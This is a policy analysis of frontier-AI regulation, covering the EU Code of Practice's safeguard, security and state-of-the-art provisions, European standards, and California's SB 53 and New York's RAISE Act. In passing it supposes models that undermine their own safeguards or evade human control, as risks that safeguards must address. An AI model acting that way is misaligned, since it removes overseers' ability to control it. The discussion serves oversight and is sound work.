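Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". That pressure might come from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, or from someone retraining the model to remove those refusals. Companies must also take into account how they release a model. Refusal training offers much weaker protection if anyone can download the weights and undo it with further training.

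The Code then lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, none of which a signatory has to use. Some are familiar, such as filtering the training data, screening inputs and outputs, teaching the model to refuse and giving access to vetted users first. Others are closer to research goals. One is a technique that provides "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which nobody knows how to provide for a large general-purpose model. Another is a defence against a model's ability to undermine its other safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how often an attack may succeed before a safeguard stops being "sufficiently robust".

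The Code's preamble extends the idea of the state of the art from testing to safeguards, a standard that the Act's mitigation duty lacks. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The extension is soft, because "often" leaves room for exceptions and the sentence is in the preamble, but it gives the AI Office a basis for asking why a signatory chose a weaker safeguard than its competitors.

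Commitment 6, on security, is more prescriptive. A signatory must set a Security Goal stating which kinds of attacker it intends to defend against. These must include non-state outsiders and company insiders, and the choice must reflect the model's current and expected capabilities. An appendix to the chapter lists security measures. A signatory that departs from the main ones must adopt an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify the substitution to the AI Office.

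The difference from Commitment 5 probably exists because security engineers have decades of experience in protecting valuable files, while methods for controlling what a language model will do are new. But the security rules also leave room for choice. The final Code sets no minimum security level and lets each company choose its own goal, whereas an older framework template by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, required at least SL3, the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company may also phase in the security measures as a model becomes more capable. That is a sensible way to spend money, but the measures may come too late if capability rises faster than the company expected.

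Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. It also stops applying to a model once the company publishes or securely deletes that model's weights.

### What the Code fixes and what it leaves open

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Every signatory assesses the same four | Which other risks count as systemic for its model |
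| Risk tiers | They are measurable, and at least one lies ahead of the model | Where each tier begins, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Safeguards for each tier | The framework describes them at a high level | Which safeguards, and in how much detail |
| Forecasts | The framework gives estimates with reasons | The dates, the method and the width of the range |
| Safety mitigations | They are appropriate and withstand attack | Which ones to use, and how robust is robust enough |
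| Security | The listed measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Which further attackers to defend against, and how to phase in the measures |
| Timing | The framework is complete two weeks before launch at the latest | When work on each safeguard starts |

Because companies set their tiers in advance, a company under pressure to launch can't simply decide that the risk it has just measured is acceptable. But Measure 1.3 lets it update its framework, and the update could move a tier. The company would have to record the change, explain it and send the new version to the AI Office. The Office would therefore know about a tier moved to allow a launch, but whether the Code prevents such a change depends on how the Office responds.

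Critics still think the Code gives companies too much say. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that come partly from the companies. Martino Lena wants a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose, as choices, what they count as "safe", which test results they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. The criticism is a little too strong for signatories, which must justify their acceptance criteria and explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model. But Martino Lena is right that two companies' answers can be hard to compare, because each company starts from its own tiers.

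Even the more detailed parts of the Code have needed further explanation. Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk and suggests which executives should hold which roles. In October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret the commitment and provided a detailed checklist. Vaguer terms such as "sufficiently robust" will need more explanation than this.

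### What a high-level description achieves

The Code comes closest to making companies specify safeguards early by requiring them to describe the safeguards at each tier. At least one tier must be one the company's model has not reached, so the framework always has to cover a danger before the model has the capability that would create it. CSET reported in 2025 that hardly any developers had defined what level of risk they would accept, so even this requirement was a step forward for most of them.

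At this stage the Code requires only a "high-level" description, which can be very general. A company could write that at the next biological tier it will use stronger refusal training, improved filters and closer monitoring of accounts. That seems to satisfy Measure 1.1, but an engineer couldn't build from it. A usable specification might require the filter to block 99% of the requests in a particular test set while letting vetted vaccine researchers through, and give an outside team 200 hours to try to break it.

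A company may have reasonable grounds for describing its safeguards only in general terms. Nobody has yet seen the model that will reach the tier, so precise figures could turn out to be wrong, and researchers may find a better safeguard in the meantime. But the company could mark its figures as provisional and revise them later, as Measure 1.3 already allows. Secrecy is a weaker reason. Attackers could exploit a detailed description of a filter, but the company sends the full framework to the AI Office and has to publish only a summary, and only in some circumstances.

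Two other provisions push companies towards more detail. The framework as a whole must be "state-of-the-art", so a vague one becomes harder to defend if competitors write better ones. A company must also justify its claim that its tiers and other criteria keep risk acceptable, which is difficult without saying how well the safeguards work. Neither provision sets a minimum. METR (2025) has published a template framework, drawn mainly from the Code, with sample wording for companies to adapt. METR says it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. The template therefore doesn't prove that a weak framework would pass, but it does show how easily a company could fill in the right headings without reducing risk enough.

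The Code requires more detail later, in the Model Report that a signatory prepares for each model. The report must describe every safety mitigation the company has put in place, how each one meets the robustness requirement, and what its limitations are. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete the full one. For future models, the report needs only another high-level description, covering the new safeguards the company intends to use as it develops the model over the next six months.

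### What the forecasts achieve

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory also estimates the time until the capability arrives, which is the right-hand side of the readiness condition. It makes a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or estimates made with other companies. The signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must also use its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates.

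A company could use a good forecast to decide when to start work. Suppose again that a safeguard needs 16 months to specify, build and test. The company estimates a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within 12 months and a 50% chance within 18. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it is 40% at 16 months, so a company that starts today has a 40% chance of reaching the tier before its safeguard is finished. If it had started four months ago, the chance would be 20%.

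The Code doesn't require this calculation. A signatory has to estimate when the danger will arrive but not how long its safeguards will take, and without both figures nobody can tell whether the safeguards are on schedule. The Code also allows the forecast to be a time range, such as "between one and three years". That range might be honest, but safeguards that take 16 months to build could then be anywhere from four months late to 20 months early.

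A forecast also does not by itself require a company to start any work. A company could predict that it will pass a tier in nine months, describe the safeguards it will need in two sentences, and put both in its framework without assigning any engineers. The rule on whether to proceed would apply once the company could foresee that a risk would soon become unacceptable, but its own criteria determine when that is.

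The AI Office, which receives every signatory's framework, could add the missing step by asking each signatory how long its planned safeguards will take to build and test. It would need staff with time to compare the answers with developments in the field. When the Code came out, the experts who had written its safety chapter warned that the Office lacked such staff. They said its people were excellent but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for their work. The experts recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

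## What counts as state of the art, and can technical standards settle it?

Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to "state-of-the-art" frameworks and testing, and the Code's preamble often sets the same expectation for safeguards. The phrase let the drafters avoid listing techniques that might soon be out of date. But neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to decide which techniques qualify. Technical standards could eventually settle part of the question, though Europe has none yet for general-purpose models.

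### What the Code means by the term

The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the safety chapter ranks measures by how advanced they are. "Best practice" is whatever providers of systemic-risk models accept at a given time as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. "State of the art" means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and some measures are more innovative than that. A technique could therefore be state of the art before any provider has accepted it.

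The preamble sets an expectation that measures will "often" be "at least the state of the art", with an exception where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. For example, a developer whose model fails at basic laboratory tasks might not need the most advanced methods to show that the model can't help anyone make a pathogen. A developer with one of the most capable models would find it much harder to rule out a risk conclusively.

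The Code's binding commitments set a higher standard for testing safeguards than for the safeguards themselves. A company must use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to check whether its safeguards withstand attack, but the safeguards only have to be "appropriate". Under the glossary, best practice can meet that standard if it is suitable and necessary for the purpose. A company could therefore test an ordinary filter with the most advanced attacks available, find its weaknesses and still argue that the filter is appropriate.

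### The Oxford memo

*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures are state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when regulators should update their expectations in light of new evidence.

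Competing claims are hard to settle because companies test their models differently. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when evaluating biological risks. Suppose one company reports that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and another reports 97%. The second filter may be better if its testers tried harder to get past it.

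Eder and colleagues argue in a memo that providers should not determine the state of the art alone. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by the nonprofit that co-wrote the memo, explains why. Best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond it, so providers' acceptance can't be the test for the state of the art. The test should be whether a claim convinces the wider field, including academics, civil society and independent specialists. Anyone could advance the state of the art with evidence that survives peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

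The memo proposes three criteria, which it bases on EU legal precedent:

- **Availability:** providers can actually adopt the measure, so a research aspiration doesn't qualify. Its inventor may keep some details back if publishing them would weaken it or create a security risk.
- **Proportionality:** the measure strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden. Where a risk is high or uncertain, a more expensive measure can be justified.
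- **Verifiability:** outsiders can check the evidence for the measure, which means documented methods and reproducible results.

The AI Office would look for gaps in current practice. Anyone could then develop a measure to fill a gap and submit the evidence through a secure channel. The Office would assess the evidence and announce any change, with the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, advising on difficult cases. The Office would also keep a register of state-of-the-art measures and restrict access to the sensitive details.

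A register would give engineers a definite target, and a company could no longer say it hadn't known what the Office expected. But the Office would need enough experts to judge the submissions, and a slow assessment would let other companies wait longer before responding.

### One developer in five

Suppose five developers have models of similar ability, and all use filters to block requests for help with biological weapons. Attackers get past these filters in 500 of every 10,000 attempts. One developer then adds a second large model that reviews every conversation about biology. This costs $60 million a year and cuts successful attacks to 50 in every 10,000 attempts. Is the new safeguard now the state of the art for the other four?

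The safeguard probably isn't best practice. The Code's definition depends on what providers accept as best, so the safeguard could in theory qualify if the four acknowledged that it is better, even if they didn't use it. But they have little reason to acknowledge this, because they might then have to pay for it.

The safeguard could still be state of the art, since a measure doesn't need wide acceptance to be at the forefront. Under the memo's criteria, it is available in that one company already runs it, although the other four would need enough information to build their own. It would be verifiable if outside testers reproduced the result, but not if the only evidence came from its developer.

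Whether a safeguard is proportionate depends on the alternatives. If there is no other way to improve the filters, spending $60 million a year stops 450 more attacks in every 10,000. But if another method costs $5 million and lets 67 attacks through, the $60 million safeguard costs an extra $55 million to stop 17 more. For most harms, that would be poor value. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the AI Office might reasonably think it worth the money, and the memo's allowance for high risks would support that view.

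Even if the safeguard met all three criteria, the other four companies would not automatically have to adopt it. The preamble's expectation applies only "often", and one of the companies might show conclusively that its model doesn't pose the risk. Another might achieve the same result more efficiently, which under the Code's preamble should itself count as an advance in the state of the art. But a company that relies on best practice or the state of the art to comply with the Code must record why it chose that measure and give the record to the AI Office on request, so any company that declined the safeguard would have to be ready to defend its decision.

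### How the clause can raise standards or freeze them

The clause can raise the minimum without anyone amending the Act or the Code. If the AI Office accepted the new safeguard as state of the art, it could ask the other four companies why their filters let through ten times as many attacks. They might install the safeguard or find something cheaper that works as well. Once most of them had done so, the safeguard would become best practice, and the forefront could move beyond it.

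But the clause can also keep common practice from improving if officials judge the state of the art by what most companies do. The developer with the $60 million safeguard would then look like an exception, and the other four would be safe as long as none of them adopted the safeguard. The clause could also discourage that developer from publishing its results, since it might have to justify later dropping an expensive safeguard it had shown to be effective. A rival might propose its own patented method as the state of the art to raise everyone else's costs.

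*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of what common practice looked like when the Code came out. The researchers searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, for passages relevant to each measure in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft. The documents included frontier safety frameworks and model cards (the reports companies publish about particular models). For most of the measures in the section's 16 commitments, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies.

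This suggests that the draft mostly built on ideas the industry already knew, which weakens the complaint that its demands were unrealistic. It is weaker evidence of how well companies protect their models, because a passage can be relevant to a measure without fully meeting it, and a company may not do everything it describes in public. Stelling and colleagues say that their comparison is not meant to indicate legal compliance. It also covers the third draft, not the final version, which came out the day before the study was published.

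The finding gives the AI Office even less evidence about the state of the art. Precedent at five of more than a dozen companies is a reason to think a measure is practicable, and perhaps that it is becoming best practice, but the state of the art is supposed to be further ahead than that. If the Office used such a survey to define the state of the art, companies would collectively set the standard the Office uses to judge them.

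### When no safeguard works

A state-of-the-art clause requires a company to match the best that anyone can do, which may not be good enough. If the best available method for stopping a model from evading human control fails in one test out of five, a company that uses it complies with the clause, but its model is still dangerous. The memo's availability criterion has the same limitation, because it excludes safeguards nobody can yet build.

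German law has long distinguished between technical standards that handle this problem differently. The Federal Constitutional Court explained the distinction in 1978, in a case about licensing a nuclear reactor at Kalkar.

| German legal formula | What a company must do | If no known method is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Follow what most practitioners in the field accept | The company follows the accepted rules anyway |
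| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | Use the most advanced methods that are workable in practice, even if few companies use them | The company uses the best workable method |
| State of science and technology | Take the precautions that the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | The authority refuses the licence |

The court also said that officials applying the accepted rules only have to find out what most practitioners think, but that the law then tends to lag behind new technology. Applying the state of the art, it said, requires officials to take sides in technical disputes. Germany used the strictest formula for nuclear plants, which can require precautions beyond what engineers can currently achieve.

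The Code's "best practice" resembles the accepted rules. Its "state of the art" includes the forefront of research, which sounds a little like the nuclear formula, but a duty to adopt it doesn't require a company to stop when research has found no answer. Officials have no licence to refuse under the AI Act, so whether the company must stop depends on the Code's separate rules on acceptable risk.

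EU legislators have since written a stricter test for another harm, the generation of non-consensual intimate images. Under the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, a provider's safeguards are adequate if they align with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. If a system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them despite the best filter on the market, the provider can't use the lack of a better filter as an excuse.

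This test would be harder to apply to catastrophic risks. For those, a regulator would have to judge the safeguard by its failure rate, as in the five-developer example, and set a maximum rate.

### How Europe writes a harmonised standard

A technical standard could make the clause more definite by specifying which test to run or which result to achieve. JTC 21, a joint committee set up by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in June 2021, is responsible for writing the harmonised standards for AI.

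The Commission starts the process with a formal request that specifies the legal requirements the standard should cover. Experts from industry, academia and society, who join through their national standards bodies, then write a draft. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, national members and other interested parties can comment on the draft during an enquiry, which is followed by a formal vote.

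After a standard is published, the European Commission checks it against the Act. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity applies only after that. The Commission explains that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, which have to show that a company following the standard has still broken the law. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but don't write the text.

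This gives a lot of influence to a committee that few outsiders can observe. A group that had been studying the process complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said it had asked the Commission which transparency rules applied to CEN and CENELEC and how varied the committee's experts were. In November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the process became more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

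### What exists for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard covers the duties in Article 55. Article 40 requires the European Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. It has put off standards for general-purpose models because it wants to see how the Code works first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

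There is a good case for waiting to write a standard, because one written now might lock in test methods that soon become useless. Companies that followed it would still benefit from the presumption of conformity until the Commission withdrew the citation or the committee revised the text. Regulators can use the Code to find out which measures work.

The drawback of standards is that they take an average of six years to develop, which the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027, companies could expect it in January 2033 at the current average, or January 2031 if the reforms achieved their goal. Developers will release many generations of models before either date.

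Under the proposed reforms, the Commission would also try to save time by setting clearer deadlines, allowing interim versions of a standard to support claims of compliance, and making more use of technical specifications from outside the official bodies. It would clarify when it can issue "common specifications", a fallback for when standards aren't ready. For AI models, an outside specification for testing filters might be available much sooner than a full standard.

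Standards would be most useful where safety work needs agreement more than new methods. A committee could define a common set of biological tests, specify how long outsiders should spend attacking a safeguard and require companies to report the results in the same format. The AI Office could then compare two companies' filters, as it would have to before deciding which was state of the art. Security controls would also suit a standard, because engineers already agree on many of them.

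A standard is less suited to identifying the forefront. Committees work by consensus, so they usually write down what most of the field already accepts. In the five-developer example, the four companies without the expensive safeguard could send experts to the committee and oppose requiring it. Where nobody has a reliable safeguard, the committee could standardise only ways of measuring the failure.

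The Commission has so far cited only one AI standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. It applies to any sector. A company could use a management standard like this to assign responsibility for testing a safeguard, but not to find out how often the safeguard is allowed to fail.

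### What California's law can point to

SB 53 also refers to standards, though in weaker terms. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or create a presumption of compliance for companies that follow them.

The obvious national document is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its international counterparts include ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems. All three are general documents for organisations that develop or use AI, and none specifies how strong a filter against biological misuse should be. The European Commission judged that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit even the AI Act's rules on quality management, because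 its goals and definitions differed from the Act's, and asked for a new standard.

"Industry-consensus best practices" could cover more specific material, such as the features that leading companies' frameworks have in common. The Code of Practice could also qualify, since several large American developers have signed it, although independent experts wrote it. But California's law doesn't specify how many companies must agree to form a consensus. Five companies' documents might be enough to show one if only five companies need the measure, but not if a dozen develop similar models.

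The phrase in the Californian clause is closer to the Code's "best practice" than to its "state of the art". If one developer in five adopted the $60 million safeguard, there would be no consensus, and the other four could leave it out of their frameworks without violating this part of the law. They would have to address it only once most of the industry had accepted it. The clause can therefore spread a safeguard that companies already accept, but it puts little pressure on them to match the leading developer.

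### Did missing standards delay the high-risk rules?

The EU's rules for high-risk AI were postponed when the technical standards they depend on ran late. The rules cover uses such as sorting job applications, scoring people for credit and controlling safety components in machines, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and rules for AI in regulated products a year later. The Omnibus delayed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

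The standards were late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes what the two bodies called exceptional and temporary measures, taken in October 2025 to speed up the work. The measures allowed the committee to skip the formal vote on a standard if the enquiry went well, and to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. Even so, the target was the last quarter of 2026, after the rules were supposed to start. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the changes could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

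Companies would have had no cited standard to follow on the original start date. According to Digital Policy Alert, the presumption of conformity for the quality management standard began more than ten weeks later, on 14 October 2026, over five years after JTC 21 was set up. The risk management standard, which has more to do with safeguards, was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 of the committee's standards as published and 35 as under development.

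The law firm Cooley says the lack of standards was the main reason for postponing the rules on stand-alone systems. The Omnibus's preamble supports this but also cites two delays that finished standards would not have fixed: member states were slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise companies, and the arrangements for checking that products comply were late.

There was also political pressure to ease the burden on European companies. According to *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), supporters presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify the rules and protect Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the Omnibus changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If that is right, better standards would have made the rules easier to follow without removing the main objection to them.

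The rules for general-purpose models also had no harmonised standard, but they began on schedule in August 2025 because companies could use the Code, even though it had arrived late. Missing standards therefore don't have to delay the rules. The Commission could have supported the high-risk rules with common specifications or other guidance, but the preamble lists those as late too.

Missing standards were probably the largest single cause of the postponement, and they made the original date for stand-alone systems very hard to keep. The postponement also happened because the national authorities weren't ready, the substitutes for standards were late, and many politicians wanted to reduce the burden anyway.

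Parliament and the member states chose fixed new dates over the Commission's proposal to link the dates to the standards, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The quality management standard took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it around May 2027, and companies will have about seven months to implement it before the rules for stand-alone systems apply.

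## What must a developer's own framework contain in California and New York?

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the central part of SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, and New York's law lists the same ten. Neither statute sets a minimum for any of them, so a developer's legal duties depend heavily on how it words its framework.

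Only large frontier developers need a framework, and size is measured by revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing therefore doesn't need one, however capable its models are. It only has to publish a short report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. In October 2026, two New York lawmakers, Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright, proposed instead to cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026).

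### Ten subjects and no levels

Four of the ten matters concern how a developer judges and controls its models, two concern security and emergencies, and four concern how it runs and checks the whole process. The framework must describe how the developer:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and manages the risks of internal use;
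- protects the weights of unreleased models, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- uses outside assessors, incorporates standards and industry best practices, organises its internal governance, and updates the framework.

The developer decides where each threshold lies. Suppose two companies set thresholds for biological weapons risk. One sets its threshold at a model that makes a novice 10% more likely to complete a difficult laboratory step, and the other at a model that can guide a novice through the entire process. The first company will probably need stronger safeguards much sooner, but both comply because both have defined a threshold.

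The statute also sets no limit on how often mitigations may fail. The developer has to describe how it applies them in response to its assessments, but either a filter that stops 99% of attacks or one that stops 80% would satisfy this item. The item on security likewise sets no minimum level of protection for model weights.

SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under SB 53, a developer could promise a month of outside testing before every release, but it would probably also be enough to write that it consults outsiders when it considers this useful.

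The order of steps in California's statute matters for the readiness problem, because a developer could comply without having started to specify the safeguards for its next model. The developer assesses a model against its thresholds and then applies mitigations "based on the results". None of the statute's ten items requires it to specify those mitigations before the assessment, set a threshold beyond its current models or forecast when it will cross one. The statute allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" but does not require them, whereas the EU's Code of Practice requires a tier that the model has not yet reached and an estimate of when it will get there.

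SB 53 gives some protection against an empty document because it defines a framework, in AGORA's copy, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A few pages about the importance of safety would contain no protocols, so California's Attorney General could argue that the company had no framework. The same argument would work against a framework that left out one of the ten matters. It would be much harder to argue that a safeguard was too weak, because the statute gives a court no standard to measure it against.

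The act comes closest to a general standard in its opening findings, where the legislature declares that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A court might consider that declaration when interpreting an unclear provision, but the Attorney General can't enforce it as a duty.

### How a self-written document becomes binding

California law requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will spend 200 hours attacking the safeguards of any model above a certain threshold. If the developer releases such a model after only 50 hours of attacks, it has broken the law. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous or hurt anyone, although the severity of the violation affects the penalty.

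If the framework had promised only "appropriate external testing", the Attorney General would first have to show that 50 hours was not appropriate. An engineer preparing a safeguard needs precise targets, but each precise target in the framework is also a promise the company can break, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording.

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the framework or other particular documents, so it should cover a blog post or an executive's speech as well as an official report.

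A statement doesn't violate the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. For example, a company that reported a 1% failure rate for a filter would probably be safe if it had tested the filter carefully, even if the tests later turned out to have missed a new kind of attack. If the company sincerely believed the figure but had never tested the filter, it would have trouble showing that its belief was reasonable.

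The ban works best against claims that someone can check, such as "We screen every request about pathogens," which is false if the company has turned the screening off for some customers. A claim like "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is much harder to disprove, particularly when the company has defined "adequate" itself.

The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue are subject to it, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $50 million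 for a model that took $500 million of computing power to train.

SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a developer skipped a promised test for four models, the Attorney General could presumably claim four violations and seek up to $4 million. Even that would be small compared with the revenue a company could earn by launching a leading model a few weeks early. The publicity from a lawsuit may worry a company more than the fine.

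SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and prohibits them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause names only large developers. A smaller company that lied about its safeguards would violate SB 53 without risking this penalty, though it might still be liable under other laws.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, because an outsider would rarely know that a test had lasted 50 hours instead of 200. The developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on any investigation.

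### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time. After making a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't have to get an official's approval or announce the change in advance.

The statute doesn't settle which version of the framework applies when a developer releases a model after changing the framework but before publishing the change. Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to cut its promised testing from 200 hours to 50, releases a model on 10 March after 50 hours of testing, and publishes the revised framework on 31 March. The developer would argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of the release. The Attorney General could reply that only the old version was public that day, and that the law requires a company to publish the framework it complies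 with.

In the meantime, the developer would have to publish a transparency report on the model by 10 March, summarising its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved and what else it did to fulfil the framework. If the report implied that the testers had spent 200 hours on the model, it could violate the ban on misleading statements. But the report only has to contain summaries, so it might not mention the number of hours.

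The justification doesn't have to meet any particular standard either. A developer could write that its competitors test their models less and that it must keep up with them. If true, this would count as a justification, and readers could judge it for themselves. The ban on misleading statements would still prohibit the developer from falsely claiming that new research had shown the extra 150 hours to be unnecessary.

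If researchers discover a new attack, a developer should be able to strengthen its safeguards the same day without waiting for an official. But the 30-day rule applies equally to changes that strengthen a safeguard and changes that weaken one. The legislature could have required advance notice only for changes that weaken a safeguard, which would have kept most of the flexibility and given outsiders time to object.

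A developer can impose such a rule on itself. Its framework must describe how the developer updates it, so the developer could promise there to consult outside experts or wait 60 days before lowering any standard. Breaking that promise would be a violation like any other. The developer could try to delete the promise first, but it would have to follow its own update procedure to do so.

Under another exception, SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal government body. If such a contract required a company to provide a model without a safeguard promised in its framework, the company could argue that California's duty to follow the framework no longer applied to that work. New York's act has no equivalent clause.

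### Redactions

A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General later sues.

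The redacted passages remain part of the framework, and the company must still comply with them, but outsiders can't check whether it does if they can't read them. The details that make a safeguard specific are also the easiest for a company to argue for hiding. For example, a company might call a filter's overall failure rate a trade secret, even though the figure would be of little use to attackers.

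A regulator could avoid this problem by reading the full version in private. Signatories to the EU Code must give the AI Office an unredacted framework, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to send one to California. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, but officials must rely on the published framework unless they obtain the full text some other way.

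### What New York changed

The original RAISE Act differed from SB 53 in several ways, including by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Hochul signed it, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the original text.

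The new text lists more clearly which documents companies must write and which reports they must send, but it doesn't make the law more specific about safeguards, because it sets no level for them. Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, describes the amendment as watering down the original act.

New York's list of ten matters is almost word for word the same as California's, but its introductory sentence is stronger. In California, a framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" each matter, while in the New York State Senate's text it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. "Handles" suggests an actual practice, whereas a company can have an approach to a problem without having done much about it.

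The words "in detail" should make it easier to challenge a vague framework. If a company wrote only that it would use "improved filters" above a certain threshold, New York's Attorney General could argue that the framework did not comply, even if the same sentence was acceptable in California. The company could fix this without improving the filters, by explaining how they worked and how it tested them. Even a filter that misses one attack in five satisfies the requirement if the framework describes it in detail.

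A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework for both, so New York's wording could improve what Californians read. Whether it does depends on how much detail New York's officials insist on.

New York's rules on changing and redacting a framework are the same as California's, as are its ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception to that ban. But the final act omits the whistleblower protections and third-party audit requirement that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An employee who discovers that a company has ignored its framework therefore has less protection under this act than under California's SB 53.

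### Incident reports

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's reporting period can also start earlier. California's begins when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a developer can't postpone the New York report by keeping its investigation open. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

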